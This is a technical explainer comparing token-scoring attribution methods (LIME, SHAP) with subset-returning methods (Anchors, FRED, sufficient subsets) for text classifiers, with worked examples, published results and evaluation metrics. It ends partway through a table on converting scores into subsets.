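# Comparing explainers that score every token with explainers that return a small subset of tokens

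## What LIME, SHAP and Anchors compute

LIME (2016), SHAP (2017) and Anchors (2018) are explainers, tools that take a machine-learning model and one input and report which parts of the input mattered for the prediction. On text, LIME and SHAP give each token an attribution score, a number that measures its influence on the prediction. Anchors returns a short list of tokens, and the prediction nearly always stays the same as long as those tokens remain in the text.

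Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To show why such a tool is useful, they trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME attributed one prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

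LIME and Anchors each highlight a set of words in such a post. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) found that the two sets often differ even for very simple classifiers, although one might expect them to match. Judging which set is better is difficult, first because of what each algorithm computes.

LIME, SHAP and Anchors all explain the predictions of a text classifier without access to its internal weights. The classifier takes a document and returns a probability for each label, say 0.8 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative" on a restaurant review, and predicts the label with the highest probability. Each method builds its explanation from the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the document, in which some tokens (usually words, sometimes pieces of words) are missing or replaced. LIME and SHAP use the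 probability, while Anchors uses only the predicted label. If removing a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.55, LIME gives that word a large score, but the removal makes no difference to Anchors because the predicted label is still "positive".

### LIME: a linear model fitted around one text

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the classifier near one document with a linear model, which is simple enough to read. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the procedure as the public code implements it.

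For a document with d distinct words, LIME picks a whole number s from 1 to d, each equally likely, then chooses s of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. It makes n copies this way and runs the classifier on each copy to get a probability. LIME's documentation gives a default of n = 5,000; Lopardo and Garreau describe the same procedure with n = 1,000.

Copies that have lost many words resemble the original less, so LIME gives them less weight. The weight depends only on the share of distinct words deleted:

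weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

The bandwidth ν, 0.25 by default, sets how quickly the weight falls as more words are removed. A copy missing a quarter of its words gets a weight of about 0.87, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing three quarters gets 0.14.

The last step is a weighted regression. LIME represents each copy as a row with a one for every word still present and a zero for every word deleted, then finds the coefficients that best predict the classifier's probability from these rows. The fit includes a small penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression), which Mardaoui and Garreau treat as negligible when there are thousands of copies and only a few dozen distinct words. A word's coefficient is its attribution score, which is positive if the word's presence tends to raise the probability of the label and negative if it tends to lower it.

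A user does not normally see all the coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues capped the explanation at K words, selected those words with a method called Lasso, and then fitted the weights on them alone. The public package has a cap of 10. LIME therefore usually returns a short list, but its length depends on a setting rather than on the classifier's behavior. Other software removes the cap. For example, the source code of ferret, a library for benchmarking explainers, sets the number of features to the number of tokens in the text, so every token gets a score. It also switches LIME from distinct words to word positions, so two occurrences of "good" receive separate scores.

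Mardaoui and Garreau worry most about the bandwidth. They know of no principled way to choose it, and in one of their experiments the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They also prove that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of copies, n, grows, but the n their proof requires rises steeply with the number of distinct words. Researchers have since proposed many modifications to LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) reviews LIME's variants, sorted by the problem each one addresses.

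### SHAP: an average over all partial texts

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and several other methods all explain a prediction as a base value plus a sum of contributions, one per feature. They then asked which contributions would satisfy three requirements. The base value and contributions should add up exactly to the model's output (local accuracy), a feature missing from the input should get zero (missingness), and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, that feature's score should not fall (consistency). Only Shapley values meet all three requirements. Game theorists had devised them to divide a payoff among players who earned it together.

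Write v(S) for the classifier's probability when only the tokens in a set S are present, and M for the number of tokens. The score of token i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change that token i makes when it joins S. The first bracket is a weight, and it has a plain reading: line the tokens up in a random order, add them one at a time, and φᵢ is the average change at the moment when token i arrives.

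SHAP scores for the two-word review "not bad" can be computed by hand. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 for the full text, 0.3 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.4 when both words are removed. Adding "not" first lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.3, a change of −0.1. Adding it second, after "bad", raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.8, a change of +0.7. The score for "not" is the average of these changes, 0.3. For "bad", the changes are −0.3 and +0.5, so its score is 0.1. The two scores sum to 0.4, the difference between the probabilities for the full text and the empty text.

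Real texts are longer, and the sum has to cover every subset. Twenty tokens have 1,048,576 of them. Kernel SHAP, the version of the method closest to LIME, gets around this by sampling. Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear regression on presence and absence, the same kind of fit that LIME makes, returns the Shapley values if the penalty is zero and each copy with k of M tokens left gets the weight

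(M − 1) / [ (number of subsets of size k) × k × (M − k) ]

LIME's weights do not have this form, so its scores break local accuracy, consistency or both. A text of ten distinct words shows how much the two methods' weights differ. If the total weight on all copies with nine words left is set to 1 for each method, copies with five words left get a total of 0.51 in LIME and 0.36 in Kernel SHAP, and copies with one word left get 0.02 in LIME and 1 in Kernel SHAP. LIME gives almost no weight to nearly empty texts, while Kernel SHAP gives them as much as nearly complete ones. This difference will matter whenever a test of an explanation keeps only a few tokens and removes the rest.

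The formula also doesn't specify what it means for a token to be absent. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the expected output given the tokens in S, then approximated it by assuming that features are independent and sometimes also that the model is linear. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish several definitions of v: fill the gaps from a reference distribution, fill them with one fixed reference input, or average over the inputs that share the remaining tokens. The first and last agree only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. Two people can therefore report different Shapley values for the same prediction without either making an error. Sarpong and Commey also cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was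 below 0.5, so explainers that score every token can't be treated as a single method when comparing them with Anchors.

For text, the SHAP package often uses the Partition explainer instead of Kernel SHAP. The Partition explainer arranges the tokens in a tree of nested groups, then divides the credit among the largest groups, then within each of them, and so on towards single tokens. SHAP's documentation calls the results Owen values. They are a variant of Shapley values computed with the players, here the tokens, grouped in advance, counting only the orders of arrival that keep each group together. With a balanced tree, the exact computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, while Kernel SHAP's grows exponentially.

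A contributor to the package argues on GitHub that the name "Owen values" is wrong, because Owen values belong to a single level of grouping and a tree with many levels yields what game theorists call Winter values. The choice of name doesn't affect the scores. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook notes a behavior that matters more for a comparison, which is that with a limited number of queries, the algorithm often leaves credit on a group without dividing it further. The notebook recommends this for text, where it is reasonable to credit a contiguous phrase. In the example above, "not bad" might then receive 0.4 as a phrase, with no separate score for either word.

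### Anchors: a few tokens that hold the prediction

In the "not bad" example, SHAP gives "not" a score of 0.3, but in "not good" the same word would presumably count against a positive label. The *Anchors* page in the documentation for Alibi, a widely available implementation, motivates the method with this same case, in which LIME gives "not" a positive score in one sentence and a negative score in another, and neither score shows which other sentences it applies to. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, replaces the score with a rule that if certain words are present, the model will predict a given label, whatever happens to the other words.

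An anchor is a kind of sufficient subset, a set of tokens that keeps the prediction the same, always or with high probability, when the other tokens change. A sufficient subset is minimal if dropping any one token from it makes it insufficient. A text can have several minimal sufficient subsets of different lengths. Suppose "superb" alone is sufficient for a positive label, and "never" and "disappoints" are sufficient together but not separately. Both sets are minimal, but the first is shorter.

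An anchor is a sufficient subset in the probabilistic sense. Its quality rests on a quantity called precision, which has nothing to do with the precision of search engines. For a document ξ and a set of tokens A,

Prec(A) = P( the label of x is the label of ξ, given that x keeps every token in A )

where x is a randomly altered copy of ξ. The default threshold is 0.95. Because nobody can compute the probability exactly, the algorithm estimates it from samples and requires that the true precision exceed the threshold with a chosen confidence, 1 − δ.

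*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) works out from the official code how the algorithm makes the random copies. It keeps the tokens in A and, in effect, replaces each other token with the placeholder "UNK" with probability 1/2. It decides separately for each occurrence of a word, so a copy may lose one "very" and keep the next, which cannot happen in LIME's default sampling. The 2018 paper described replacement by similar words of the same part of speech, but the official package uses the placeholder by default.

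For "not bad", if A contains only "not", half of the copies are intact and labelled positive. The other half read "not UNK", which has a probability of 0.3 and is labelled negative, so the precision is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if A contains only "bad". Only the two words together reach the 0.95 threshold, with a precision of 1, so they form the anchor. In longer texts, the coin flips keep on average half of the free tokens in each copy, so a three-word anchor has to preserve the label alongside a random half of the document. The algorithm seldom tests whether the anchor would preserve the label alone.

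Many sets pass the threshold, including the whole document, whose precision is always 1. Anchors chooses among them by coverage, the share of inputs to which the rule applies. *MAnchors* (2025), a paper on speeding up the method, formally states the objective as finding the rule with the largest coverage among all rules that meet the precision threshold with probability at least 1 − δ.

For text, if coverage means the share of randomly altered copies that contain the anchor, and every token survives with probability 1/2, then a copy contains all the tokens of an anchor A with probability (1/2)^|A|, where |A| is the number of tokens in A. A three-token anchor therefore covers one copy in eight, whether it consists of "the food was" or of rare adjectives. Since coverage depends only on length, the shortest anchor always has the largest coverage, as Lopardo and Garreau note, and the method searches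 for the fewest tokens that reach a precision of 0.95.

The equivalence depends on that definition of coverage. *A Sea of Words* also considers another definition, the share of documents in a real corpus that contain the anchor. One restaurant review in the paper has the anchor "great", "not", "bad", "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12, meaning 12% of the reviews contain those words. Under this definition, an anchor of two common words can have higher coverage than an anchor of one rare word, so length is only a rough substitute for coverage. The default implementation still minimises length, because counting through a corpus takes a lot of computation and often no corpus is available. *Nothing Else Matters*, a 2016 forerunner of the method, had already made the shortest high-precision anchor part of its objective, because it treats length as a proxy for the effort of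 reading the explanation.

As with the Shapley sum, there are too many candidates to check them all. Anchors starts with the empty set and adds one token at a time. At each length it keeps only the few most promising candidates and extends those, a strategy known as beam search. It judges candidates by their estimated precision, and each estimate requires queries to the model. To limit the queries, it uses a method from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which studies how a gambler can find the best of several slot machines in few pulls. It keeps upper and lower confidence bounds on each candidate's precision and spends further queries on the candidates whose ranking is still uncertain. The search ends when a candidate passes the threshold.

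The default search may miss the shortest anchor, because two words that work only together can look unpromising when just one of them is in the set. This seems to matter little in practice on the texts that Lopardo and colleagues tried. *A Sea of Words* compares the default search with an exhaustive one and reports very similar outputs. The search can also return an empty anchor, with a coverage of 1. This happens when the label stays the same under random masking at least 95% of the time with no token held fixed, which, according to Alibi's page, can be typical of very imbalanced datasets.

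### Other methods that return subsets

Anchors is the best known of several methods that return a small subset of tokens. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of features that lead to the same decision when all other features are missing. They find them by backward selection, masking features one after another from the full input. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) restates the condition as requiring that the subset alone keep the class probability above a threshold and that no smaller part of it do so. The method then collects further subsets with no features in common until the rest of the input can no longer reach the threshold. Such a subset can be tested on a single text with everything else masked, whereas an anchor has to hold across many partly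 masked copies.

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) uses proof instead of sampling. Each explanation is a subset of words that guarantees the same prediction when the other words are replaced, provided the replacements stay within a bounded region around the original words' embeddings (the vectors the model uses to represent words). The subset is also minimal by a measure the user picks, such as length. The bound is necessary because related methods from formal logic allow any replacement, and the only subset certain to preserve the prediction may be the entire text.

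FRED returns token scores and a different kind of subset. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) defines this subset as the smallest set of tokens whose joint absence lowers the average confidence by a given share, 15% by default. FRED computes the average over about 3,000 altered copies of the text, in which each token is changed with probability 1/2. In the paper's example, "poor drinks, decent food, great service", the average is 0.556, so the copies that lack the chosen tokens must average 0.473 or less. A single token's score is the drop in average confidence when that token is absent. FRED can mask tokens or replace them with words of the same part of speech and the opposite sentiment, and it considers sets of up to ten tokens.

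A set of tokens whose removal lowers the confidence can be quite different from a set that is sufficient by itself to keep the label. With masking, the four versions of "not bad" have an average confidence of 0.40. The versions without "not" average 0.25, a fall of more than a third, while those without "bad" average 0.35, a fall of 12.5%. FRED would return "not" alone, although that word by itself does not keep the positive label. In a review where either of two words is enough to keep the label, the sufficient set is the smaller one, since both words have to be removed before the confidence drops far.

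### Two statements that no single metric can test

Attribution scores rank tokens by their average influence across many partial versions of the text. Scores of 0.3 and 0.1 for "not" and "bad" don't show that neither word is enough on its own to keep the label. An anchor is a small set of tokens that is enough to keep the label, with a stated probability, when the other tokens are altered in a specified way. It doesn't rank its tokens, and a token outside it may have had a large influence that wasn't needed to keep the label.

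Each of the usual metrics assumes one of these forms. A deletion curve plots the classifier's confidence as tokens are removed in order of importance, so it requires a ranking of every token in the text. An anchor of four tokens in a 50-token review does not rank the other 46, and the four themselves could go in any of 24 orders. Precision, as Anchors defines it, requires a set. LIME's ten displayed words can be treated as a set, but ten is a default, and some of the words may have negative scores, which mark them as evidence against the label. Keeping only the first three words would usually change the precision.

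To compare the two kinds of explainer, researchers must convert one's output into the other's form, and the conversion adds information that the explainer did not supply. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) shows how much freedom they have in choosing a conversion. Its method needs importance scores from every explainer, but Anchors gives none, so the paper builds them from the anchor's conditions. Each feature in the anchor scores 1 minus the share of samples in the dataset that fall within the range the anchor sets for it. Once the anchor is fixed, a feature's score depends on how rare its condition is in the dataset, not on how strongly the feature affects the classifier's output.

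## What each method names when the model's rule is known

Such conversions are easier to judge on a classifier with a readable rule. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, argue for starting with such models. Nobody can guarantee that an explainer behaves as expected on a cutting-edge model, but on an interpretable model we can check its output against the known rule. If the explainer picks out odd words there, the model is not the cause.

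### A rule with two ways to be positive

One classifier that Lopardo and Garreau tried labels a review positive (1) if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad", and negative (0) otherwise. The review "Not bad, the soup was good" contains all three words. The classifier ignores "the", "soup" and "was", so only eight versions of the review matter, one for each subset of the other three words. Five are positive: the four that contain "good", and the one with only "not" and "bad". The versions with only "not", only "bad" or none of the three words are negative.

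The Shapley values come from adding the three words one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the output goes from 0 to 1 exactly once, and the word added at that point gets full credit. "Good" gets the credit when it is added first or second, which happens in four of the six orders. When "good" is added last, the output is already 1, and the credit goes to whichever of "not" and "bad" was added second. "Good" therefore scores 4/6, or 2/3, and the other two words score 1/6 each.

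A LIME-style linear fit gives different numbers. If each word stays with probability 1/2 and all copies count equally, a word's coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. With "good" the output is always 1, and without it the average is 1/4, so the coefficient is 3/4. With "not" the average is 3/4, and without it 1/2, so the coefficient is 1/4, and "bad" gets the same. The linear model fits the classifier badly, predicting 1.25 for the full review and 0.5 for "not bad" when the classifier returns 1 for both. LIME's actual weighting gives more weight to nearly complete copies, and on a review containing only these three words, its default settings would give about 0.8 to "good" and 0.6 to each of the others. All three schemes rank the words in the same order.

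Anchors holds some words fixed and measures what share of the versions containing them are positive. With nothing fixed, five of the eight versions are positive. Fixing "not" leaves four versions, three of them positive. Fixing "good", or both "not" and "bad", leaves only positive versions.

| Words | Shapley value | Linear weight | Precision when fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1 |
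| "not" | 1/6 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| "bad" | 1/6 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| "not" and "bad" | – | – | 1 |
| none | – | – | 5/8 |

The review has two minimal sufficient subsets, "good" by itself and the pair "not" and "bad". In Lopardo and Garreau's runs, Anchors returned only "good", because it is the shorter subset. LIME gave "good" the highest score, "not" and "bad" equal positive scores, and the other words almost nothing. Both outputs are correct, because all three words can affect the label but "good" alone is enough to keep it.

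Each output also omits information about the rule. Anchors returns "good" both for this classifier and for one that checks only for "good", so a reader of the anchor cannot learn that "not bad" would have been enough. Attribution scores can also be the same for different rules. A stricter classifier that requires "good" together with at least one of "not" and "bad" has the same Shapley values on this review (2/3, 1/6 and 1/6) and the same equally weighted linear coefficients (3/4, 1/4 and 1/4), yet "good" alone no longer earns a positive label. Anchors distinguishes the stricter classifier from the original because the precision of "good" drops to 3/4 under the stricter rule, and the anchor has to include a second word. LIME's default weighting also distinguishes them, but only by the sizes of the scores (about 1.2 and 0.4 under the stricter rule, against 0.8 and 0.6), and few readers would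 know how to interpret that difference.

### A word that disappears when it occurs once more

Anchors can also leave out a word that the rule requires. Lopardo and Garreau tested it on a classifier that labels a review positive only if "very" and "good" both occur. For "Food is very very very very good!" Anchors usually returned both words. When they added a fifth "very", it usually returned "good" alone. LIME scored the two words equally, however often each occurred.

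Anchors masks each occurrence of "very" separately, with probability 1/2, so a copy of the text loses the word only if every occurrence is masked. With m occurrences, at least one survives with probability 1 − 2^(−m), which is the precision of an anchor containing only "good". With four occurrences, that precision is 0.9375, below the 0.95 threshold, so Anchors has to add "very". With five, it is about 0.969, so Anchors returns "good" alone.

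Lopardo and colleagues prove that, in general, Anchors can drop a required word that occurs at least log₂(1/ε) times, where ε is the error that the threshold tolerates. The word must occur four times at a threshold of 0.90, five at 0.95 and seven at 0.99. When several words are missing from the anchor, the probabilities that at least one copy of each survives are multiplied. Suppose the rule requires three words and two of them occur five times each. Leaving out both gives 0.969 × 0.969, or about 0.94, which is below a threshold of 0.95, so Anchors can drop only one of them. If they occur six times each, the product is about 0.97 and Anchors can drop both.

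The breaking point also changes when the rule has two alternatives. Lopardo and Garreau tried a classifier that accepts either "not" with "bad" or "very" with "good", and found that when one word of a pair repeats often enough, its partner becomes sufficient alone. If "not", "bad" and "good" occur once each, four occurrences of "very" make "good" sufficient. With "good" kept, the classifier rejects the text only when all four occurrences of "very" are masked (probability 1/16) and "not" and "bad" do not both survive (3/4), so the precision of "good" is 1 − 3/64, or 0.953. LIME gives all four words the same score however often one of them repeats.

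Lopardo and Garreau call this behavior surprising and undesirable, especially because the user does not control where the break comes. The anchor is accurate about precision, since the label stays the same in more than 95% of the masked copies that keep "good". But it is misleading as a description of the rule, because a reader would expect "Food is good" to be positive and the classifier labels it negative.

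An explainer that scores each position separately gives each occurrence of a repeated word little credit. LIME avoids this only because, by default, it removes all occurrences of a word together. If the rule requires "good" and at least one "very", and the text has one "good" and five occurrences of "very", the Shapley value of "good" is 5/6, because "good" completes the rule unless it is added before every "very". Each "very" gets 1/30. Scored as two distinct words, they would get 1/2 each. Part of the apparent difference between scores and subsets is therefore a difference between treating words and treating positions as the unit, and mixing the two units in a comparison will lead readers to attribute it to the wrong cause.

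### Checking against the heaviest words of a logistic model

The examples so far use hand-written rules. To measure the disagreement over many real reviews, Lopardo and Garreau used logistic models, which multiply each word's value by a learned coefficient, add up the products and convert the sum into a probability. The values are TF-IDF weights, which are higher for words that occur often in the document and are rare in the corpus. Each product is that word's contribution to the sum, so the explainers' output can be compared directly with the true ranking of the words in a review.

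Their measure, the ℓ-index, compares the words an explainer picks with the words that truly contribute most. If the anchor for a review has N words, the ℓ-index compares those words, and LIME's N highest-scoring words, with the N words that truly contribute most. Each comparison uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two sets share divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. For example, two two-word sets with one word in common have a similarity of 1/3. Each method's ℓ-index is its average similarity over the test reviews.

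On positive reviews, LIME's ℓ-index was 0.96 for restaurant reviews, 0.95 for Yelp and 0.94 for the film site IMDB, compared with 0.67, 0.29 and 0.22 for Anchors. Anchors was also much slower on the longer texts, averaging 34 seconds per IMDB review against 0.7 for LIME. Lopardo and Garreau conclude that LIME is better at finding the most important words, but they qualify this by noting that an anchor need not coincide with the words with the largest weights.

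The remark describes a bias in the test, because the target is a ranking. An explainer can return a correct subset and still score poorly. Suppose a model computes −2 + 5 for "good" + 4 for "great" and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. A review with both words has two minimal sufficient subsets, each a single word with a precision of 1. If Anchors returns "great", that subset is sufficient, but its similarity to the heaviest word, "good", is 0. If Anchors picks between the two at random, its expected ℓ-index is 0.5, while LIME ranks "good" first and scores 1. LIME also has an advantage because it fits a linear model and the target here is a list of linear coefficients.

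If such ties explain the low scores, Anchors should do better on reviews where fewer sets are sufficient. We can check this with a closely related 2023 experiment by Lopardo and colleagues. They trained logistic models on three review datasets with the same names and again measured how much each anchor overlapped with the same number of top-ranked words. They also reported results separately for reviews that the model classified with less confidence.

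| Anchor's overlap with the top-ranked words | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive reviews | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Confidence below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Confidence below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Their explanation is that a confident prediction survives the loss of many words, so many anchors of the same length pass the threshold and the official code picks among them more or less at random. Their idealized version of Anchors, which checks every candidate set, would choose the most precise of these. They show that for linear classifiers, this version adds words roughly in order of weight until the set passes the threshold. They found a similar pattern in neural networks when ranking words by the gradient of the output. In a three-layer network on Yelp, the overlap was 0.50 over all positive reviews and 0.82 on those with confidence below 0.75.

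Ties therefore account for most of the gap on Yelp but leave much of it unexplained on IMDB, where the overlap reaches only 0.59 even on the least confident reviews. Repeated words may explain part of the rest. The 2022 target multiplies a word's weight by its number of occurrences, whereas Lopardo and colleagues found that Anchors ranks words by weight per occurrence. If "tasty" has a weight of 1 and occurs four times, and "superb" has a weight of 3 and occurs once, the 2022 target ranks "tasty" first with a contribution of 4. Anchors would pick "superb", because fixing one occurrence of it secures 3 points, compared with 1 for "tasty". LIME also ranks "tasty" first, because it removes every occurrence at once and measures the loss of all 4 points. The 2023 figures use weight per occurrence, as Anchors does, which may be why they are slightly higher even over all reviews.

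### Minimal subsets as the standard for scores

The ℓ-index measures Anchors against a ranking taken as the truth. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, part of a line of work in formal logic, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) instead take the minimal sufficient subsets as the truth and measure Shapley values against them. They count a subset as sufficient only if its features guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, with no threshold or sampling. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient subset and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that an adequate score should be zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones.

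*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four features, each 0 (off) or 1 (on). The model works like an alarm with a mute switch (feature 1) and three sensors. The alarm sounds (output 1) only when the switch is off and exactly one sensor is on. In the input to explain, the switch and all three sensors are off, so the alarm is silent.

The three sensors form the only minimal sufficient subset. If all three are off, the alarm stays silent whatever the position of the switch, but if any one of them is free to change, the alarm can sound. The switch is therefore irrelevant. For the Shapley values, let v(S) be the average output when the features in S keep their values and the rest are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The alarm sounds in 3 of 16 cases with nothing fixed, and in 3 of 8 with the switch fixed at "off". Averaged over all orders of fixing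 the features, fixing the switch changes v by 0.1719, and fixing each sensor changes it by −0.1198. The irrelevant switch therefore has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms.

A defender of Shapley values can argue that the scores get the direction of each influence right, since the switch being off makes an alarm more likely and the sensors being off make it less likely. For the probability of silence, the label the model gave, the signs reverse: −0.17 for the switch and +0.12 for each sensor. Ranking features by their support for the prediction would put the three sensors on top, and these form the minimal sufficient subset. Similarly, the word "terrible" may have a large negative score in a positive review, and nobody would expect to find it in a set of words sufficient for the positive label.

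Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate this reply and reject it, arguing that the switch plays no role in either setting the prediction to 0 or changing it, so its score should be neither positive nor negative. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary variables on each of the 16 possible inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, at least one input had an irrelevant feature whose score was larger in absolute value than a relevant feature's. In 11.7%, this happened with two scores of the same sign, where the defense based on signs does not apply.

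Those percentages count a function if even one of its 16 inputs shows the problem. Counted by input, the larger figure falls to about 10% and the same-sign figure to about 1.1%. Most functions in such a census also look nothing like a text classifier. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that functions with these defects exist for any number of features above two or three, so the problem is not confined to very small functions. The proof does not show how often a trained classifier behaves this way on ordinary text.

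The two standards cannot conflict when adding a word can only help the positive label, as in the soup example, and absent words are removed. The classifier then outputs 1 on a set of words exactly when that set is sufficient. A word scores above zero if it belongs to some minimal sufficient subset, because it changes the output at least once, and zero otherwise, because it never does. Outside this class of rules the standards can disagree, for example when a word counts against the label, as "terrible" does in a positive review, or when a feature helps the label in some contexts and hurts it in others.

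In another example from *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values*, one feature can either raise or lower the output. The output is 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if feature 1 is 0 and feature 3 is 1. When all three features are 1, the output is 1 and the minimal sufficient subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Feature 1 is in one of these subsets, but its Shapley value is 0 because its contributions cancel. With feature 2 fixed at 1, fixing feature 1 at 1 raises the average output from 3/4 to 1. With feature 3 fixed at 1 instead, fixing feature 1 lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2. The word "not" can behave like this, as in "not bad" and "not good". A score near zero can therefore belong to a word with no effect or to a word with strong effects in opposite directions, and a list of minimal sufficient subsets would distinguish the two.

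The dispute is about what "no influence on the prediction" means. Under Shapley's theory, a feature is guaranteed a score of zero if it never changes v(S), whichever other features are fixed. The mute switch does change v(S), so giving it a nonzero score is consistent with the theory. Huang and Marques-Silva want zero for a feature that never helps to guarantee this one output. Both readings are reasonable, but a user who wants to know which words to leave unchanged to keep the same label needs Huang and Marques-Silva's.

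### Scores that agree with the subsets

Huang and Marques-Silva first proposed replacing Shapley values with a method that lists all minimal sufficient subsets and scores each feature by how often it appears in them, giving more weight to smaller subsets. Irrelevant features appear in none of these subsets, so they score zero. However, the number of minimal subsets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

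Later work kept Shapley's formula but changed v, the function it uses to value each set of features. *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) traces the misleading scores to the usual choice of v, the expected output, and proposes replacements. As a simple illustration, suppose v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. For the alarm, the value changes only when the last of the three sensors joins the set, so each sensor gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0. For the soup review, the scores stay at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 because the old and new v are the same there. Every feature still gets a score, but the score now measures how much the feature contributes to guaranteeing the prediction.

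A score corrected to be zero exactly for the irrelevant features is unlikely to be quick to compute, even where the ordinary Shapley values are. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values* considers a family of logical circuits for which the ordinary values are quick to compute. The corrected score would reveal which features are relevant, and for these circuits that question is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known.

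Approximating Shapley values adds a separate error. Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six small datasets with binary features, computed exact Shapley values and compared them with the output of the SHAP package. The package ranked the features in the same order as the exact values on 113 of 3,200 inputs, or 3.5%. So when an explainer built on Shapley values disagrees with the known rule, an evaluator has to check whether the exact values also disagree or only the estimate does. For a short rule, working out the exact values by hand, as above, takes minutes and is worth doing before deciding which is at fault.

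### Planted shortcuts and synthetic classifiers

Hand-written rules are tiny, and nobody knows the full rule a trained network follows. A planted shortcut is a compromise that makes part of a trained network's rule known. The evaluator inserts artificial tokens that determine the label into some of the training texts, trains the network, confirms that it has learned to follow them, and checks whether an explainer picks them out. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2022) used this design to test methods that score every token, including LIME and several based on gradients, on two kinds of network. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method reputed to be too simplistic worked very well for the language model BERT.

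That study ranked tokens and did not include Anchors. Extending it to subsets would take some care because a planted token may not be the only sufficient one. If the planted token signals "positive" in an enthusiastic review, the word "superb" may be enough to keep the prediction positive even in copies without the planted token. The review then has two minimal sufficient subsets, and an anchor of "superb" is correct although it misses the shortcut. Reviews whose ordinary words point to the opposite label avoid this problem because their predictions depend on the planted token, which both kinds of explainer should name.

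Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, builds synthetic, transparent classifiers instead of planting a token in a trained one. Because the reason for each decision is known, he can use these classifiers to score both explainers that return feature importance and explainers that return rules. Few other designs include both families. The evaluator must still decide what the true explanation of a decision looks like.

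Decision trees, a common way to write transparent classifiers, show that an explainer's score depends on what counts as the truth. One tree for the soup rule first checks for "good" and, if it is present, returns "positive". Another checks for "not", then for "bad", and checks for "good" only if one of them is missing. Both trees give the same label to every possible review, but for "Not bad, the soup was good", the decision path consists of "good" in the first tree and of "not" and "bad" in the second. An evaluator who treats the path as the truth gives the anchor "good" full marks with the first tree and zero with the second. If the truth is every word that the rule mentions, the anchor has a Jaccard similarity of 1/3, and LIME's three positive words have a similarity of 1. If any minimal sufficient subset counts as correct, the anchor is correct with either tree, and LIME's three words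 are too many.

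## Turning scores into subsets and subsets into scores

The rule a trained network follows is rarely known, so most comparisons test an explanation by changing the text and recording how the model's output changes. Testing Anchors the same way as LIME or SHAP requires converting at least one of their outputs, and there are several ways to turn scores into a subset or a subset into scores.

### From scores to a subset

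A subset built from token scores usually contains the k tokens with the highest signed scores, the k tokens with the largest absolute scores, all tokens with positive scores, or all tokens with scores above a cut-off.

Suppose a classifier gives an empty text a 0.50 probability of being positive, and gives the review "Terrible parking and slow waiters, but the soup was great, fresh and warm" a probability of 0.65. Suppose also that each word shifts the probability by a fixed amount: +0.25 for "great", −0.20 for "terrible", +0.12 for "fresh", −0.08 for "slow", +0.05 for "warm", +0.01 for "the" and 0 for every other word. These amounts are then the correct attribution scores.

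The table shows scores for four subsets taken from this explanation. The sufficiency score is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on the selected tokens alone, and lower is better. The comprehensiveness score is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on the text without the selected tokens, and higher is better.

| Rule | Tokens selected | Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness score |
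|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3, signed | great, fresh, warm | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Top 3, absolute | great, terrible, fresh | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| All positive | great, fresh, warm, the | −0.28 | 0.43 |
| Above 0.10 | great, fresh | −0.22 | 0.37 |

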